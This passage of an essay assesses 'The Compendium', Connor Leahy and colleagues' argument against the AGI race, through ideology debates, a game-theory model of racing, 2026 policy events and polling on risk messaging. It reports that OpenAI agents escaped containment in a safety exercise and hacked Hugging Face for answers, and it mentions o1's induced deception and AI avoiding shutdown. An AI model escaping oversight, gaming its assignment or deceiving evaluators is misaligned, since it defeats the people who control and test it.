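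The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give the account closest to Leahy's. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these beliefs share the hope that technology will transform humanity and its long-run future. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and Russian cosmism, and argues that the AGI race grew out of the movement. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google but argues that the ideology is just as important.

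Some of the history supports *The Compendium*'s account. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes how money from tech billionaires turned effective altruism from a niche philosophy into a mainstream movement, and how interest in catastrophic AI risk was growing quickly when Anthropic launched in 2021. Hao also writes that Anthropic benefited from presenting itself as the principled alternative to OpenAI, so its ideology is hard to separate from its marketing.

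Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the TESCREAL label is informative. The doubt is reasonable because the label covers people who want opposite things. Torres told Religion News Service, for *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), that these disagreements resemble a family dispute between people who share most other beliefs. But if the same worldview leads some people to build AGI and others to campaign against it, the worldview alone can't explain why anyone builds it. Leahy's narrower category avoids this problem, since it includes only people who think building AGI themselves will make the future better.

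A combination of these explanations fits the evidence best. Ideology explains who founded the companies and why they started early, and profit explains the scale of the race since then. There are too few cases where the two motives conflict to tell which usually prevails, and most of them involve Anthropic.

### Whether joining the race makes sense

Companies usually defend racing by saying that others will build AGI anyway, so it is better for careful people to get there first. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Leahy rejects this comparison. He says that if China races to AGI, everyone dies, and if the United States races too, everyone dies slightly sooner. He also criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued that the US must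 win the race, for making a long case that AGI is near and then assuming that people will muddle through on alignment.

Leahy's argument works if loss of control is almost certain, which he believes because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. At lower risks the answer can change, as some invented numbers show. Let extinction be worth 0 and the best possible future 1. A rival is racing. Its AGI would be worth 0.3 to us if it stayed under control, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. Staying out is then worth

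0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

If we join, we have an even chance of finishing first with an AGI worth 0.9 to us, so the average prize rises to 0.6. Both sides now hurry, which raises the risk to 30%. Joining is worth

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42,

and we should join. But if hurrying raises the risk to 70%, joining is worth only 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and we should stay out. The two choices are equal at a risk of 60%. Joining doubles the prize in this example, so it makes sense unless it more than halves the chance of survival.

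Even if the risk of disaster is 99% either way, joining the race is still worth more than staying out (0.006 against 0.003). Leahy's argument therefore also requires the time before the disaster to have some value, as it surely does. If a year of ordinary life for everyone is worth 0.01, bringing the disaster forward by four months loses more than joining gains.

The kind of treaty needed also depends on what each side would do if the other stopped. In the version with the lower risks, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If a world without AGI is worth more than that, each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and a treaty with good inspections might be enough. If a world without AGI is worth only 0.6, each side would want to race whatever the other did, even though both would prefer 0.6 to the 0.42 they get by racing together. In that case, the two sides face a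 true prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would need penalties as well as inspections.

Leahy also says in the interview that racing may be rational given a company's local incentives. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that racing gains nothing, unless people underestimate the risk or race for money and status they can enjoy before any catastrophe. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause makes sense only if going ahead leaves a reasonable chance of a good outcome, so much of its disagreement with Leahy is about the size of the risk.

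Leahy has practical advice for an executive who feels trapped. In Amodei's place, he would tell the president that he couldn't stop alone and ask for everyone to be stopped together. He would also build a political coalition and push for international cooperation. This advice is sensible in either kind of game, and an executive could follow it without agreeing with Leahy about the odds.

### The account tested against 2026

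Leahy's sequence implied that Big Tech would absorb the utopists and that states would then back the race. Big Tech hasn't absorbed Anthropic, at least in terms of formal control. Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, describes the arrangements for the company's stock market listing, which took place in November. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders, including any large technology company, have very little say. By Leahy's reasoning this is bad news, because he considers utopists more dangerous in charge than Big Tech.

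The US government did get involved, but it acted against the company that Leahy had accused of steering it. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how, on 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat to national security and barred it from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. OpenAI and others quickly offered to take its place, so the refusal did nothing to slow the race. But a company interested only in profit would probably have agreed to the government's terms, so the refusal is some evidence that Anthropic's stated principles affect what it does.

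Relations between the United States and China fit Leahy's forecast only in part. *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, the competitive thinking Leahy warned about. But *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the talks nor the channel limits what anyone may build, though a treaty to stop the race would have to start with contacts of this kind.

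## How readers and the public respond to the wording

Leahy and colleagues wrote The Compendium partly to build the public support that a treaty to stop the AI race would need. Writing for newcomers, they relied more on a few strong words than on technical detail. On the front page, they warn of extinction in the first sentence and write that AIs able to outsmart humanity would mean "game over". Elsewhere they write of gods, utopists and a race, and in the prologue, of evil. Readers who commented on the announcement objected to some of this wording, and pollsters have since tested similar language on the public.

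### Gods, utopists and evil

The word "god" makes one step of the argument easier to accept. Anyone who pictures a machine with a god's power and no interest in people will readily agree that it could wipe out humanity. But the word is no reason to think that anyone will build such a machine or that it would be indifferent to people, and sceptics dispute both points.

The terms "race to AGI" and "utopists" direct attention to people instead of machines. They suit Leahy's aim of separating those who oppose AGI from those who would accept it in the right hands, because under these terms a researcher who joined Anthropic to make AI safer is a utopist in a race. In the summary, Leahy and colleagues also call most of the debate about whether AGI is possible "rooted in pseudoscience", and write that the companies have co-opted many efforts on safety and governance. This wording makes their position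 clear, but it also insults some of the people best placed to help them.

The prologue is harsher still. Its phrase "machines of hateful competition" is probably a play on *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei's 2024 essay about the benefits of AI. One reader suggested replacing "hateful" with "indifferent", since indifference is more likely and would be enough to cause extinction. The same reader disliked the prologue's use of the old saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing. The worry was that people might read it as accusing AI developers of trying to cause harm, decide that the authors don't understand the situation, and stop reading.

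One of the authors replied that the adversarial tone was deliberate, that the rest of the document was different, and that they were waiting to see whether the tone put people off. This is a fair answer about tone, but the complaint was also about accuracy. In their summary, the authors write that powerful AI systems are dangerous "not because they are malicious", which is hard to reconcile with the word "hateful".

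Another reader made the opposite complaint, that it is dishonest to say a dangerous AI need not be hostile. Bank robbers want money and have no particular wish to hurt anyone, but people still call them malevolent if they don't care who gets shot. On this view, the talk of indifference describes much the same thing as films about killer robots and only distances the argument from them. The first reader has the better case, because The Compendium's argument from the extinction of other species is about unintended harm.

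### Disbelief, evolution and modest remedies

One reader tried the argument on family and friends, who almost always reacted with disbelief. They expected an AGI to cooperate and follow ethical norms, and asked why it would do something as extreme as killing everyone. The reader advised the authors to admit early on that the claim sounds crazy and to promise an explanation. One author replied that this kind of hedging makes a writer sound "far more uncertain and defensive" than he wants to.

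But the reader hadn't asked for hedging, since a writer can be certain of a claim and still tell people that he understands why they doubt it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a little evidence for the reader's advice. It describes focus groups that rated messages about AI risk in July and August 2026. In the second round, the researchers acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants found the danger more believable than in the first round. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the acknowledgement may not be the reason.

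Readers disagreed about the first sentence of The Compendium's introduction, "A few million years ago, something very strange happened". It leads to the point that human brains, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, have had far more than three times the impact. One reader warned that an opening about evolution could lose roughly 40% of Americans. Another replied that evolution is true, and that arguments picked for their popularity usually aren't very persuasive because they aren't the writer's real reasons. A third saw nothing wrong with choosing whichever true arguments an audience will accept.

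One commenter, a former creationist, thought that leaving out evolution would gain little, because most religious conservatives deny that humans could go extinct. If so, the word "extinction" is a bigger obstacle for this audience than any mention of evolution. They preferred to leave religious conservatives to other campaigners, such as PauseAI US, which had begun working with religious organisations.

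One reader found the title grandiose. A more important criticism was that The Compendium calls AI the most important issue in the world and says nearly everyone is handling it wrongly, but then asks readers to post on social media and talk to their friends. The reader who made this criticism wondered whether anyone should leave a good job to do that. This reader thought better examples would be the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose public warnings had recently achieved more than their technical research, and about ten less famous researchers who had left technical work to advise policymakers.

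One of the authors explained that they had cut a final section on how the suggested actions would together prevent extinction, because they couldn't make it clear enough before their deadline. They had written the suggestions for newcomers and hoped that people who knew the field would get in touch. Without that section, The Compendium is meant to make people act but doesn't explain how their actions would help.

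### A correction, and what the comments can show

The Compendium gives an electricity figure of 1,000 households, but a reader calculated about 121,000, which shows how much one word can matter. An average American household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.23 kilowatts on average over the year's 8,760 hours. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips draws about 150 megawatts, or 150,000 kilowatts, and dividing that by the household average gives the reader's result.

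The Compendium probably confuses power, the rate at which a data centre uses electricity, with the total energy that one training run takes. Meta's model Llama 3 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, at roughly 3.75 × 10^-12 joules each, or about 42 million kilowatt-hours in total. That is enough to supply some 3,900 households for a year. A rougher estimate for GPT-4, which counts only the energy used by the chips, gives 900 to 1,700 households. The difference between power and energy matters because The Compendium names power consumption as the most likely obstacle to further progress, and a company can't run a data centre on power that the grid can't deliver.

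Leahy and colleagues promised to check this figure and to reread the research on OpenAI's o1 model. They had presented doubts about reports of o1's deceptive behaviour as an example of people explaining away a warning sign. A reader objected that the doubters had good reason, because the evaluators had induced the deception while testing the model's capabilities.

These comments are useful for finding errors but are poor evidence of how the wording affects the public. The commenters chose to respond, and many knew enough to check chip counts or propose ways of aligning AI. The authors wrote for a different audience, and they reported that non-technical readers complained much less about the missing detail on extinction. Those readers may have found the argument convincing, or they may not have noticed the gap. Most comments about creationists and sceptical relatives were also predictions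 of how other people would react.

The Compendium drew less discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and colleagues posted the same announcement. The post received one comment, about a footnote that gave the cost of training per million tokens (fragments of text). That figure means little without knowing the size of the model. The two podcast episodes about The Compendium had its authors as guests, so they publicized it but were not independent reviews.

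Critics outside the AI safety movement object to this way of talking about AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating AGI or superintelligence as destiny places it above democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports a related view, that "doomerism" is another form of hype for the industry. Neither was responding to The Compendium, which discusses corporate accountability at length. But AlgorithmWatch's point about the environment applies to the passage on electricity, which treats power consumption only as something that might slow AI.

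### What the public makes of the terms

Most people don't use the field's terms the way The Compendium does. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports on a survey that asked American adults when various kinds of AI would arrive, without defining them. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. By The Compendium's working definition, AGI can do everything a human can do on a computer, so it could hardly arrive three years before human-level AI. A poll that asks about AGI without explaining it may therefore measure little more than how people react to the word "general".

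Extinction is easier to understand, but warning of it doesn't seem to rally people well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk, the category that includes extinction, performed worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, 66% of whom considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop "Superhuman AI". Loss of control also scored 66%, and concentration of power scored 65%. These results suggest that people don't dismiss the danger, though they may accept a reason without acting on it.

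In the same survey, 79% of people who knew a lot about current AI considered extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of those who knew little. But the knowledge test covered whether AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already believed alarming things about AI scored higher. The gap therefore doesn't show that informing people will alarm them.

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. It used an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. Afterward, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Participants reported these changes themselves just after reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

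In the focus groups, a real incident was more persuasive than expert warnings. In the first round, Engagious cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script instead described the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

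The Compendium doubts that a "warning shot", an early incident that alerts people, will get governments to coordinate. The focus groups suggest that hearing about one can at least persuade voters.

### AGI, superintelligence or frontier AI

Campaigners have to decide which kind of AI they want to stop or regulate. One reason to target AGI is that the companies say they are building it. A ban on AGI would also take effect before anyone could build something more dangerous. But the public may need convincing that AGI and more dangerous AI are linked. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many researchers think "Expert-level AI" could lead to Superhuman AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents expected Superhuman AI to follow quickly.

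They were also somewhat more willing to accept the earlier stage. For Expert-level AI, 56% wanted it never developed, or developed only once people could confirm it was safe and controllable, compared with 64% for Superhuman AI. The gap is only eight points, so a campaign against AGI would not necessarily lose much support. In a separate survey of 1,509 adults, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", with 16% opposed. That wording describes something close to AGI without using the term.

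The word "superintelligence" describes the danger more directly, and most later campaigns used it. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan from autumn 2024, proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Unless superintelligence is defined very broadly, such a ban could leave companies free to build AGI. Leahy considers that fatal if the step from AGI to superintelligence takes only six months.

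Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll that asked 1,004 likely voters about almost the same demand, a prohibition on superintelligence. 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed and 24% were not sure. When the pollsters asked whether operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, 69% strongly agreed and only 14% were not sure. The first question did not define "superintelligence", and the unfamiliar word may explain some of the difference. But a prohibition is a bigger demand than an off switch, so the poll can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the policy.

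Rules for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, have a practical advantage because governments can test those systems now. They are also popular. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models beat a temporary ban on building anything more powerful by 66% to 21%. The same ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, so support for it depended heavily on the alternative.

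Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The question wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) helps explain this. The 82% agreed with a statement presented with no counterargument or rival policy. In the choice between standards and a ban, the standards included guardrails to stop AI "from evading human control", so voters could choose them and still believe that they were preventing the outcome The Compendium warns of. This is the weakness of targeting frontier AI, because governments could set testing and reporting rules for every new model without ever deciding whether companies may build superintelligence.

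By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign statement, which combines several of these terms. The statement mentions the risk of extinction and the threat that superintelligent AI poses to security, but in it ControlAI asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which a politician can support without endorsing a ban.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and announced a bill that covers all three targets. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That definition includes AGI by The Compendium's working definition, and a strict court might decide that it includes some models already on sale. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal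 agency had set rules, and the agency would monitor frontier systems. Anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

Common Dreams reports that 68% of the more than 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with a majority of Republicans in favour. The pollsters asked about the temporary pause and the permanent ban together, so the result doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone. Common Dreams describes the banned systems as ones that surpass human cognition and resist being shut down, a much narrower category than the bill's.
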